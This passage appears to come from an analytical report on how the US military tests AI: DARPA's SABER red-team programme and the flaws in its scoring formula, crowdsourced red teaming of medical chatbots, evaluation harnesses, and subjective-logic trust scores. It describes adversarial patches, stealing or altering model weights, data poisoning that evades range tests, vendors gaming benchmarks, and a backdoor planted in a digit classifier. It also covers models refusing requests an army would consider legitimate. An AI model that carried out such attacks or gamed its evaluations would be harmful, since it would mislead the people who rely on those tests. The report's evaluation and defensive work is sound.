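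Intelligence officers might estimate q from what the enemy has done so far, which could be good enough for planning next week's deliveries. But an average also leaves out which runs the enemy chooses to attack. He might attack only one run in 100 and pick the convoy that carries ammunition for the next day's assault.

The 60% is also uncertain because, like any attack success rate, it depends on the threat model. A better-designed board might stop the truck every time. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers move away from fixed lists of attacks and measure how quickly adversaries can find new ways to exploit a system, and how quickly its developers can counter them. If a red team needs two weeks to design a board that works and the developers need two months to retrain and retest the model, the truck will be vulnerable most of the time. Those times would depend on the skill of the red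 team, but the army could not learn them from a single failure rate.

What the testers can report is a separate rate for each set of conditions. For the truck, the results might look like this:

| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Failure rate at most (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, daylight, no attack | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Rain or dust, daylight, no attack | 100 | 2 | 6% |
| Night, no attack | 0 | – | Unknown |
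| Dry road, daylight, printed boards designed without access to the truck's model | 20 | 12 | 78%, for these boards only |

The limits hold only for the version tested, and only if the runs were independent and typical of their conditions. Adding up the columns gives 14 failures in 420 runs, or 3.3%, but that figure mainly reflects how the testers divided the runs among the conditions.

With separate rates, a commander can work out how often the enemy could attack before the truck fails too often. If she can accept failures on 5% of runs, and the rates for dry roads in daylight really are 1% without an attack and 60% with one, the truck is good enough as long as the enemy attacks fewer than about seven runs in 100. She can compare that figure with what her intelligence officers expect, and revisit it when the first boards appear.

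## DARPA's formula for scoring a red team

How often printed boards stop an army's trucks depends on who designs the boards, so the trucks' failure rate under attack reflects the attacker's skill as well as the trucks' weaknesses. Certified red teams test the Pentagon's networks by attacking them, but in March 2025 the Pentagon had no comparable team for AI. That month, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited companies to help build one. DARPA wants the SABER program to produce a red team, a kit of attack tools and a tested way of using them on AI-enabled systems in the field. DARPA also set out a formula for scoring the team, and SABER's manager has suggested that the formula can indicate how much risk a system carries.

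The programme covers AI that interprets data, such as a model that recognises obstacles or targets, but not generative AI. According to DARPA's programme web page, *SABER*, the red team will attack ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

### Why laboratory attacks can mislead

DARPA argues that most published attacks on AI took place in controlled settings and may misrepresent how well they would work in a military operation. Researchers often assume that the attacker has the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, and can feed the model any input, without asking how an enemy would steal the weights or get an altered picture in front of the model. They also tend to attack one picture at a time, whereas a moving vehicle's camera records an object from changing distances and angles, in changing light. DARPA treats the published results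 as an upper bound on how well attacks would work in the field, and considers it an open question whether real attacks would come anywhere near it.

Like the patch tests on vehicles, two other experiments give this view mixed support. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes digital patches that cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but printed versions cut it only to 0.88. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that people wearing printed patches became effectively invisible to detectors in various real scenes.

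DARPA's upper bound also applies only to the kind of attack the researchers tried. An enemy without the model's weights will probably design a worse patch than a researcher who has them, but may not need a patch at all. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said that work on AI security had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the training data. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the danger from patches and still understate the danger to the whole system.

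### Two exercises, eight experiments

SABER has three groups of participants. Contractors develop the attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single kit. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects. The "blue teams" lend the vehicles and drones they have already developed.

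The tools fall into four groups: physical objects such as printed patches, attacks calculated from a model, cyberattacks, and electronic warfare such as interfering with a sensor. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for bidders, marks eight places to use them, from the training data to the scene in front of the camera.

Every attack must work through the AI. The team may break into a vehicle's computer to steal the model's weights, or change the weights so that the vehicle steers badly. The team is not allowed to take over the steering directly, although a real enemy would be willing to.

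| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain | Small helicopter-type drone |
| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed | Make it fail reconnaissance or strike missions |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical and thermal cameras |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first experiment, the government team uses only existing tools, which gives DARPA a baseline. The team starts using the contractors' new tools in the second experiment.

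DARPA promises the attackers no system access in advance, which rules out passwords, pre-installed backdoors and copies of the model. Less than three weeks later, DARPA was more flexible in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It told bidders that the team would get general information about each system, and that the experiments would cover several levels of access, from "white-box" (full knowledge of the model) to "hidden-box". Testing at several levels is a sensible way to find out how much protection secrecy gives a system.

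DARPA had hoped to start in November 2025, but the contracts began in February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a Lockheed Martin contract worth up to $4.7 million that runs until the end of January 2028. DARPA received 51 bids for it. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

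If DARPA has kept to its timetable since February, the exercise with the ground vehicle began in June 2026, and the third of its four experiments was due in November. DARPA has not published any scores. It may never publish many, because SABER is classified up to the secret level and contractors need the agency's permission to publish their results.

### How the formula works

DARPA calls the score "AI red team effectiveness". With R for the score, the formula is:

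R = 1/(wP·P + wT·T + wC·C)

P = N/B, where N is the system's performance under attack and B is its performance without one. P is 1 if the attack has no effect and 0 if the system achieves nothing. T is the time the team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is the attack's cost. DARPA scales both to run from 0 to 1. The three weights, wP, wT and wC, add up to one and reflect how much each part matters in a given operation. R rises when attacks do more damage, take less time or cost less. The time and cost terms revive the older idea of adversary work factor.

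Suppose a red team uses printed boards to slow the hypothetical army truck from an average of 5 metres per second to 3, so P is 0.6. The team takes ten days out of a maximum of 20, so T is 0.5. It spends $40,000 out of a maximum of $100,000, so C is 0.4. With equal weights, the denominator is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.5, and R is 2.0.

The team then finds a cheaper printer and spends only $10,000. C falls to 0.1, the denominator falls to 0.4, and R rises to 2.5. The truck is unchanged and still travels at 3 metres per second under attack, but R rises because it measures the team and the truck together. The lower price does matter to the army, since an enemy could afford four times as many boards, but it is a property of the attack.

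DARPA's targets are for R to exceed the baseline by 10% by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth. If the first version of the boards had set the baseline, the cheaper printer alone would have raised R by 25%, enough to meet the target for the third experiment.

The score also depends on the chosen maximums. If the maximum cost were $400,000, the original $40,000 would count as 0.1, and R would be 2.5 without any change to the truck, the boards or the price. DARPA plans to decide how to scale time and cost after the first experiment in each exercise. The weights may also differ between the ground vehicle and drone exercises, so their scores will not be directly comparable. These details come from the original announcement, and GovSignals' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists two later amendments to it.

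A more serious problem is that the formula adds damage, time and cost together, so saving time and money can make up for doing no damage. The table compares four attacks under two sets of weights.

| Attack | P | T | C | R, equal weights | R, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original boards | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.85 |
| Cheaper boards | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.08 |
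| Attack that stops the truck completely, at maximum time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.67 |

With equal weights, a red team scores best by doing nothing. DARPA would not accept that as an attack, but a nearly useless sticker that costs a few dollars would score almost as well. Giving damage more than half of the total weight solves the worst of this problem, because an attack that stops the truck then always scores higher than doing nothing. DARPA has not published the weights it uses.

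P also has limits. A truck that averaged 3 metres per second could have made every run at that speed, or made three runs in five at its normal 5 metres per second and stood still on the other two. Some dangerous attacks might not lower the speed at all. If a pattern made the truck overlook a person in the road, the truck would keep driving at 5 metres per second and P would be 1.

DARPA's example of data poisoning would be hard to score for a similar reason. An intruder alters the training data so that the model does badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. Since the exercises take place on test ranges, P could stay close to 1 for an attack that would be disastrous in a war.

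### Whether 1/R stands for risk

Bastian describes 1/R on one slide as "a proxy measure for operational security risk". In the example with the boards, 1/R falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after the team finds the cheaper printer, even though a truck that an enemy can slow down for a quarter of the price is surely at greater risk. 1/R would also fall if the boards slowed the truck more. By the formula, 1/R seems to measure resistance to attack, while R rises with risk.

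Another oddity on the same slide is that, for the drone, it lists B as the mission success rate but N as the mission failure rate. The table shows P when N is the success rate under attack and when it is the failure rate, assuming the drone completes 80% of its missions when nobody attacks it.

| Missions completed under attack | P, if N is the success rate | P, if N is the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
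| 40% | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8/0.8 = 1 |
| None | 0/0.8 = 0 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |

If N is the failure rate, P rises as the attack does more damage. That would make 1/R behave a little more like a measure of risk. But the red team would then score lower for bringing down more drones, and 1/R would still fall when attacks became cheaper or faster.

In the announcement, DARPA defines P as performance under attack divided by performance without an attack, with a value between zero and one. N should therefore be the drone's success rate under attack. Bastian's slide also defines N as performance under attack, so "failure rate" is probably a loose description of what the red team is trying to cause.

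The announcement does not support the claim about risk. Its table for the metric contains only the baseline and the three targets, and DARPA does not mention 1/R anywhere in the text. DARPA says the score "more directly measures the performance" of the government team, which is a better description of what the formula does.

Correcting the inverted fraction would still not make R a measure of risk, because risk also depends on how likely an enemy is to attack and on what the army loses if the attack succeeds. The formula includes neither. The rules of the exercise also exclude some attacks. A truck whose steering an enemy can hijack by radio might get a reassuringly low R because the red team is not allowed to try that attack.

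### What the score can compare

R is most useful for comparing two teams that attack the same truck, or two trucks that face the same team, with everything else held constant, which is hard to do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers compare attack success rates for generative AI and found that many comparisons did not support the conclusions drawn from them. The paper considers first whether the two quantities are worth comparing, and then whether the tests measure them accurately. A medical trial would fail on the first point if it compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

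SABER could easily run into the same trouble. A team's score when it has the model's weights measures something different from its score when it has to steal them. The score of the best attack out of ten also measures something different from the average of all ten. The announcement does not specify which of these R should describe.

Comparing a team with its own baseline has another problem, because by the fourth experiment the team will have attacked the same vehicle three times. Bastian hypothesizes that a team with the latest techniques and tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. The natural test would be to give a second team the same practice but only the old tools. DARPA's published plan includes no such team, so a 40% rise could come from better tools or from more familiarity with the vehicle.

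The vehicle may also change. According to Bastian's slides, its developers are trying to make it drive faster, in increasingly difficult terrain. Dividing by the vehicle's speed when it isn't under attack accounts for it being slower on a hillside, but not for the possibility that it is easier to fool there.

Chance could also account for changes of the size DARPA is looking for. Suppose a drone completes 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 8 of 20 under attack. P is 0.5, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. With equal weights, T at 0.5 and C at 0.4, R could then be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.5. The team couldn't distinguish a 10% improvement from chance without flying many more missions, which is hard to do in a week.

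Even so, a common attacker would improve on the Pentagon's current rules, which leave each programme to decide how hard to attack its own system. If one team spent a week attacking each programme's vehicle with the same tools and access, any large difference in the results would probably come mostly from the vehicles. Car-safety testers do something similar when they drive different models into identical barriers. The results help buyers choose a car, even though they don't measure a driver's chance of dying on the road.

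A barrier stays the same from year to year, but DARPA wants its red team to keep adopting new techniques, as an enemy would. A vehicle tested in 2028 might then look worse than one tested in 2026 only because the attackers had improved. Testers could keep an unchanged copy of the toolkit for comparisons and use the newest version to search for weaknesses. They would still have to allow for changes in the people using the toolkit.

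None of this produces a trust value for a single system. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) nevertheless says that SABER, if successful, will "ultimately ensure that warfighters can trust the AI to complete their mission". The programme's own targets concern the attackers' performance, since R rises as they get better at stopping the mission. DARPA also told bidders that making the systems more robust is outside SABER's scope, although the red team will share its findings with the systems' developers. Any gain in trustworthiness would have to come from the developers' repairs, and someone would then have to attack the repaired system again.

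A commander deciding whether to use the truck would learn more from the numbers used to calculate R than from R itself. One of Bastian's charts already plots performance, time and cost on separate axes, and DARPA says it designed the metric to show a range of possible trade-offs. For the truck, the report could state that a team with no access to the model slowed it from 5 metres per second to 3, after ten days' work and at a cost of $40,000.

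## Crowdsourced red teaming of medical chatbots

SABER and the Pentagon's manual for operational tests both leave out generative AI, but the Pentagon is considering the technology for its hospitals. In January 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the results of a trial in which more than 200 people looked for faults in large language models, the generative models behind chatbots. They produced more than 800 findings, but it is hard to know what that number means for a doctor who wants to use one of these models.

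### The pilot

CDAO (2025) calls the method crowdsourced red teaming. Organisers invite many people to probe a system instead of hiring a few specialists, which yields more data and draws on a wider range of experience. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran this exercise with the Pentagon's health agencies.

The participants included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025), they were volunteers who invented realistic cases rather than using patients' records. They tested three popular models on summarising clinical notes and answering requests for medical advice.

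Officials described the findings as "potential vulnerabilities and biases" (Defense One, 2025). A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics and could affect the military healthcare system, but disclosed little else. The organisers sensibly masked the models' names during the test to avoid biasing the results. The Pentagon also declined to name the three models afterwards, so a hospital choosing a chatbot can't tell whether it was one of them.

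CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets (fixed sets of test questions) for evaluating future vendors and tools. It was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the Pentagon run similar exercises.

Humane Intelligence has published more detail about other work. The Royal Society's *Science x AI red teaming workshop note*, which the Society's staff drafted with Humane Intelligence, names the model (Meta's Llama 2) and quotes some of the prompts and answers. CDAO could have done the same without compromising patients' privacy, because the medical cases were fictional, but it may have had other reasons not to, such as not wanting to help attackers.

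### Findings and rates

CDAO did not announce how many attempts the volunteers made, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. 800 findings would be a rate of 10% if the volunteers made 8,000 attempts (about 40 each), but 1% if they made 80,000 (about 400 each).

Organisers can record the total number of attempts. In 2023, Humane Intelligence helped run a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants held about 17,000 conversations with eight language models, and the judges accepted about 2,700 as successful attacks, or roughly 15%. That rate applies only to the contest's tasks and participants, but it is more informative than the number of successes alone.

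Comparing models without the number of attempts can be seriously misleading. Suppose the 800 findings in the medical pilot were divided like this:

| | Findings | Attempts | Findings per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 8,000 | 5 |
| Model B | 250 | 2,500 | 10 |
| Model C | 150 | 1,000 | 15 |

Model A has the most findings and the lowest rate. Its only fault may be that the volunteers liked it and kept using it.

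Even a rate would be hard to interpret. Thirty volunteers might report the same wrong dose for the same drug, which would add 30 to the total unless someone merged the duplicates. Findings could also differ in severity, from a clumsy sentence to a summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy. Because the volunteers were looking for trouble, the rate would not apply to ordinary consultations. To estimate the rate in those consultations, testers would need a random sample of the requests that doctors actually make.

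Language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model omits the patient's allergy in one summary out of 20. A volunteer who has it summarize the note once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The advantage of a crowd is that if 200 volunteers each try it once, at least one of them will almost certainly see the error. But a list of findings may give the same weight to an error that occurs in 5% of summaries and one that occurs in all of them. Repeating each troublesome prompt, say 100 times, would show the difference.

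### Estimating what a team missed

Testers can use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws neither team found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and then counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a medical chatbot and another finds 50, including 20 that the first team also found. The second team has found a third of the first team's 60 flaws. If it found a third of all the flaws that exist, its 50 flaws are a third of the total, which must be 150:

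estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

Together the teams know of 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 flaws, so about 60 remain undiscovered. Because the teams have only 20 flaws in common, chance alone could easily move the estimated total by 30 or 40 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that each flaw is equally easy to find. The second assumption is nearly always wrong. Both teams will probably notice that the chatbot recommends a drug to someone allergic to it, but they are much less likely to notice that it gives slightly worse advice to women over 60 with kidney disease. The easy flaws increase the overlap between the teams' findings, which makes the teams look more thorough than they are.

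The following invented case produces exactly the same results as before, but the chatbot has 350 flaws:

| | Flaws that exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Hard to find | 300 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 350 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

The formula still gives 150, which misses 200 of the flaws, nearly all of them hard to find, so testers should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

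The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on summaries and the other on advice, they may share only two flaws, and the formula gives 1,500. The result also depends on what reviewers count as the same flaw. One reviewer might treat a wrong dose of ibuprofen and a wrong dose of paracetamol as two flaws, and another as one. Matching 25 flaws between the teams would lower the estimate to 120, and matching only 15 would raise it to 200.

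CDAO could have tried this without a second exercise by randomly dividing its more than 200 volunteers into two groups after the event and comparing the groups' findings for each model. A small overlap would have been a good reason to keep testing.

### Critics and defenders

The missing figures are part of a wider problem. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed industry exercises and published research. They found that teams often had vague aims and differed in what they tested, who took part, what resources they had and what happened to the results. They say red teaming can be valuable but warn that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

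Part of this criticism applies less to the medical pilot, because it had two defined tasks and participants who understood them. But its reporting is weaker, since outsiders don't know which models the volunteers tested, how serious the findings were or whether anyone fixed them.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar et al., 2025) argues that red teaming began as a way to question an organisation's plans and assumptions, but that with generative AI it has narrowed to a search for flaws in models. This leaves out the people and procedures around the model. A summary that omits an allergy is most dangerous when a tired doctor reads only the summary. Volunteers looking for mistakes will probably read the notes as well, so their findings reveal little about how often the doctor would catch the error.

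Defenders of red teaming reply that critics expect it to do something it isn't meant to do. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team make this case by distinguishing red teaming, which can discover new kinds of harm, from benchmarking, which measures known ones. In one product that processed videos, the team found a flaw that no list of chatbot questions would have revealed: an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file.

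On this view, a red team discovers a problem and a fixed test then measures how often it occurs. Suppose a volunteer finds that a model has left a penicillin allergy out of a summary. Testers could write 200 varied notes that each mention an allergy, have the model summarise them, and count the omissions. Six omissions would be a rate of 3% for notes of that kind. Testers could also give the same notes to a rival model or to the next version. CDAO wanted its benchmark datasets for roughly this purpose.

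This is a good defence of the pilot, but it also means that the 800 findings were material for a measurement that CDAO had yet to make. If the testers build the benchmark only from questions that three particular models answered badly, a fourth model with different weaknesses may get too high a score. Someone therefore has to keep red teaming new models and adding questions to the benchmark.

### The request for an evaluation system

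In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for something closer to a permanent testing system. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), they called the project MYSTIC DEPOT and wanted benchmarks for government work and an "evaluation harness", software that can run the same tests on any vendor's AI and score the results.

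The harness also had to support automated red teaming, in which software sends adversarial prompts to a model. The software can log every attempt, which provides the missing denominator for the success rate, but automation also makes that number easy to inflate. Suppose a program sends 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 are slight variations on an attack that the model always resists. If 300 of the other 1,000 succeed, the overall success rate is 3%, even though the model fails against 30% of the more varied attacks.

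Someone also has to assess the answers, and no hospital has enough doctors to read 10,000 of them. Developers often use a second language model for this. Microsoft's red team found that such models could recognise hate speech but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, so clinicians would at least have to check a sample of the model's assessments.

Other parts of the request address weaknesses in the medical pilot. One, according to ExecutiveGov, is a requirement to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. For example, if doctors working from full notes overlook 2% of allergies and a model's summaries omit 3%, doctors who rely on the summaries might overlook 4% because they stop reading the notes.

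Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that DIU also wanted bidders to establish what counts as a good score. A chatbot that scores 97% on allergies would omit about 30 patients' allergies if a hospital used it to summarise 1,000 notes that each mention one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the hospital does now and who checks the summaries.

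Bidders had to show how their benchmarks would resist "gaming", such as a vendor training its model on the test questions. NIST has addressed the same risk outside the military with an evaluation platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, July 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

DIU gave companies until 24 March to respond, less than two weeks after it published the request. DIU says in *Work With Us* that it often awards contracts of this type within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant an award by late June. It does not appear to have announced a winner, so it is unclear whether anyone is building the system.

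Without such a system, each office has to rely on its own tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill that would have the defence secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. If those requirements covered red teaming, it would be easy and useful to ask for the number of attempts as well.

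### When an answer counts as a failure

Calculating a failure rate from a log of attempts requires somebody to decide which answers are failures. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a study of commercial models by the evaluation company Vals AI, shows how much can depend on that decision. Researchers asked models to find people and military targets in drone and satellite images. They tested 14 models from eight developers (EconoTimes, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026). About half identified targets as soon as the researchers asked (Terrill, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, 2026).

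Vals AI counts this compliance as a failure of the models' safeguards, because armed groups could use the same commercial models. An army that has bought a model to find targets in drone footage would instead count refusals as failures. If a model complies with 70 out of 100 requests, its failure rate is 70% under Vals AI's requirement and 30% under the army's.

Some answers fail under either requirement. Models in the study often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Many also marked a school next to a military complex in Minab, Iran, which the United States had bombed in February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians, most of them children. An army that wanted a model to comply would still have to count these as errors, which would raise the failure rate under its requirement above 30%. Vals AI did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law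 of war, so the army couldn't determine the size of that increase from the study.

The medical pilot's volunteers would have had to make similar decisions. Suppose a chatbot refuses to say how much of a strong painkiller a wounded soldier can safely have. For a medic far from a hospital who needs the answer, the refusal is a serious fault. But the developer of a chatbot for soldiers' families might want it to refuse and advise them to call a doctor. Unless the organisers tell volunteers which of these chatbots they are testing, one volunteer may report a refusal as a finding and another may report an answer that gives the dose.

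## Combining evidence into one trustworthiness score

Once testers have decided which answers count as failures, they can calculate a failure rate for one kind of test. But an official deciding whether to field a system usually has several kinds of evidence, such as a recall figure, a red-team report and a file on how the developers built the model, and may want them combined into a single score. MITRE staff have proposed a metric based on how a programme specified and built its system. Other researchers use subjective logic, a form of probability theory, to turn counts of good and bad results into a score.

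### The MITRE checklists

Pomales and Charnetzki proposed their "trustworthiness metric" in September 2025 in support of the Pentagon's developmental test office. The test lead completes a set of checklists with the programme manager and other experts, and the answers lead to recommendations for the test plan.

They show only one checklist in full. It covers derived requirements, which are the detailed requirements a programme office writes when it breaks down a general one. For example, "Find armoured vehicles" might become "report a vehicle within two seconds" and "keep working at −20°C". The table groups the checklist's 14 items and gives invented answers for the hypothetical drone.

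| Subject | What the requirements should do | The drone |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Involve users in writing them; let users correct the model and report problems | Yes to both |
| Model | Favour models that people can interpret; identify likely biases and ways to reduce them | Yes to both |
| Limits | Set the hardware's limits; define what happens outside the model's safe range | Hardware limits only |
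| Security and privacy | Secure the sharing of data; include cyber defences based on threat documents; protect personal data | Yes to all three |
| Upkeep | Log activity for audits; monitor performance to show when to retrain; provide a way to swap the model; support deployment; update the requirements as the design changes | All except a way to swap the model |

A "no" changes the tests but does not fail the programme. If the hardware limits are undefined, for example, the testers test the hardware until it fails. An AI expert examines the written procedure for swapping the model, or, if there isn't one, the testers ask for a demonstration during live testing.

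The metric can guide adversarial tests, but it doesn't include their results. The last assessment must take place before the programme writes its test strategy, so a later red-team attack cannot change the answers. The drone gets a "yes" for cyber defences because its requirements mention them, and it would keep that "yes" even if penetration testers later replaced its model file in an afternoon.

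Pomales and Charnetzki describe the metric as quantitative, but they give no weights or formula. If an official simply counted the answers, the drone would score 12 out of 14, or 86%. A drone with no cyber defences and no performance monitoring could get the same score, though it would be a much worse choice for a war.

The metric also lacks published evidence that it works. MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), which described an earlier version of the idea, invited four or five programmes to try its recommendations. One goal was to learn about a system's trustworthiness from how engineers built it. Two years later, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilots, and no results seem to be public. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook, which the same test office issued seven months before the proposal, has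 no section on a trustworthiness score.

To validate the metric, the office could apply it to 20 programmes and see whether those with more "yes" answers did better in later tests. It would have to give all 20 the same tests. Otherwise, a programme with undefined hardware limits would be tested to failure and would look worse for that reason alone.

If the metric passed, it could help justify the starting confidence that engineers need to calculate a failure rate with Bayesian methods. Another process from MITRE (2024) produces something more modest, a plan that stays with the system after deployment. Its users first identify what assurance they need, then rank, evaluate and manage the risks.

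### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic starts from test results or other countable evidence. In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, its inventor, Audun Jøsang, replaces a single probability with three numbers that represent belief that a claim is true, disbelief in it, and uncertainty, and that add up to 1.

A single probability doesn't show whether it rests on good evidence or none. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, compares a fair coin with a planet in a distant solar system. Someone might give a probability of 0.5 both to heads and to life on the planet, but they know a lot about the coin and almost nothing about the planet.

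Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use the standard formulas. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

If the drone finds the vehicle in 8 of 10 trials, belief in the claim that it finds vehicles is 8/12, or 0.67. Disbelief and uncertainty are both 2/12, or 0.17. To get a single value, analysts usually add half of the uncertainty to the belief, which gives 0.75.

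| Favourable and unfavourable trials | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

A commander can tell from the three numbers how much evidence there is, but not from a percentage or the single value. An untested drone gets 0.50, and so does one that missed half the vehicles in 100 trials. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, call the first condition vacuity (missing evidence) and the second dissonance (conflicting evidence).

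The 2 in the formulas is a convention. It has the same effect on the single value as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Analysts who want more evidence before drawing a firm conclusion can choose a larger number. With 10 in place of 2, the same ten trials give a belief of 0.40 and an uncertainty of 0.50.

A large number of observations can also make uncertainty look too small. Herd and colleagues applied the formulas to a learned detector that had found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, and got an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then increased this figure themselves because they might not know enough about the quality of the test data. This was sensible, but the formulas can't be used to calculate how large the increase should be.

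### How to count a failed attack

Suppose a red team tries ten attacks on the drone and one succeeds. Before using the formulas, evaluators have to decide how much the nine failed attacks count as evidence that the drone is trustworthy.

| Rule for the nine failed attacks and one success | r | s | Belief | Single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each failed attack is a full favourable observation | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
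| Each failed attack is worth a fifth of one | 1.8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Failed attacks are worth nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| One success refutes the claim | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The drone and the attacks are the same in every row, but the score falls from 0.83 to 0. The right rule depends on the claim. If the claim is that most attacks like these will fail, the first rule is reasonable. If the claim is that an enemy with the red team's means cannot hide a column of vehicles, the last rule is better, because the enemy will repeat the attack that works.

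The second rule is a compromise for testers who treat a failed attack as weak evidence of security, but the "fifth" is a guess, because nobody knows exactly how likely the team was to find a weakness. The first rule also lets a team inflate belief by adding feeble attacks. If it added 90 and they all failed, belief would rise from 0.75 to 0.97.

Simple counting can make a score rise after a failure. Suppose the drone starts with 8 successful trials and 2 failed ones, then has 9 more successes and 1 more failure. Belief rises from 0.67 to 17/22, or 0.77.

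Herd and colleagues considered this unsuitable for safety. They monitored their cone detector in simulated driving and recorded a violation whenever it missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Their rule adds the new counts, but then moves some belief to disbelief for any violations. Belief fell as soon as violations appeared and recovered slowly as the detector performed better.

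A slow recovery makes sense if the detector missed some cones because others were in front of them, but it makes less sense after an attack. If an enemy uses a printed pattern to hide a tank and then stops using it for six months, the drone's score would recover even though the weakness remained.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a stricter approach. It treats evidence against a claim as a "defeater", and the main claim stays unsupported until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a remaining doubt. This suits a demonstrated attack better, because uneventful flights cannot cancel out the attack, however many there are. Someone has to show that a repair works or take responsibility for using the drone without one.

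### Trust scores for a neural network

Researchers can also apply subjective logic inside a model. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) attaches belief, disbelief and uncertainty values to a neural network's inputs and to its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Trust in a parameter falls if training keeps making large corrections to it. The method then combines these values along the network's calculations to produce a trust value for each answer.

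In one experiment, researchers poisoned a third of a set of pictures of handwritten digits by putting a small patch in the corner and swapping the labels of the 6s and 9s. The trained network correctly read 98% of both ordinary 3s and ordinary 6s, but it misread 99% of 6s with the patch. An accuracy test on ordinary pictures would not have revealed this backdoor, but the trust values did, averaging 0.88 for ordinary 3s and 0.50 for ordinary 6s.

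The researchers had told the method which pixels and labels to distrust, which a defender usually wouldn't know. But when they estimated trust in the pictures from the data, there was still a gap, with scores of 0.78 and 0.50. This is a promising result for detecting poisoned models.

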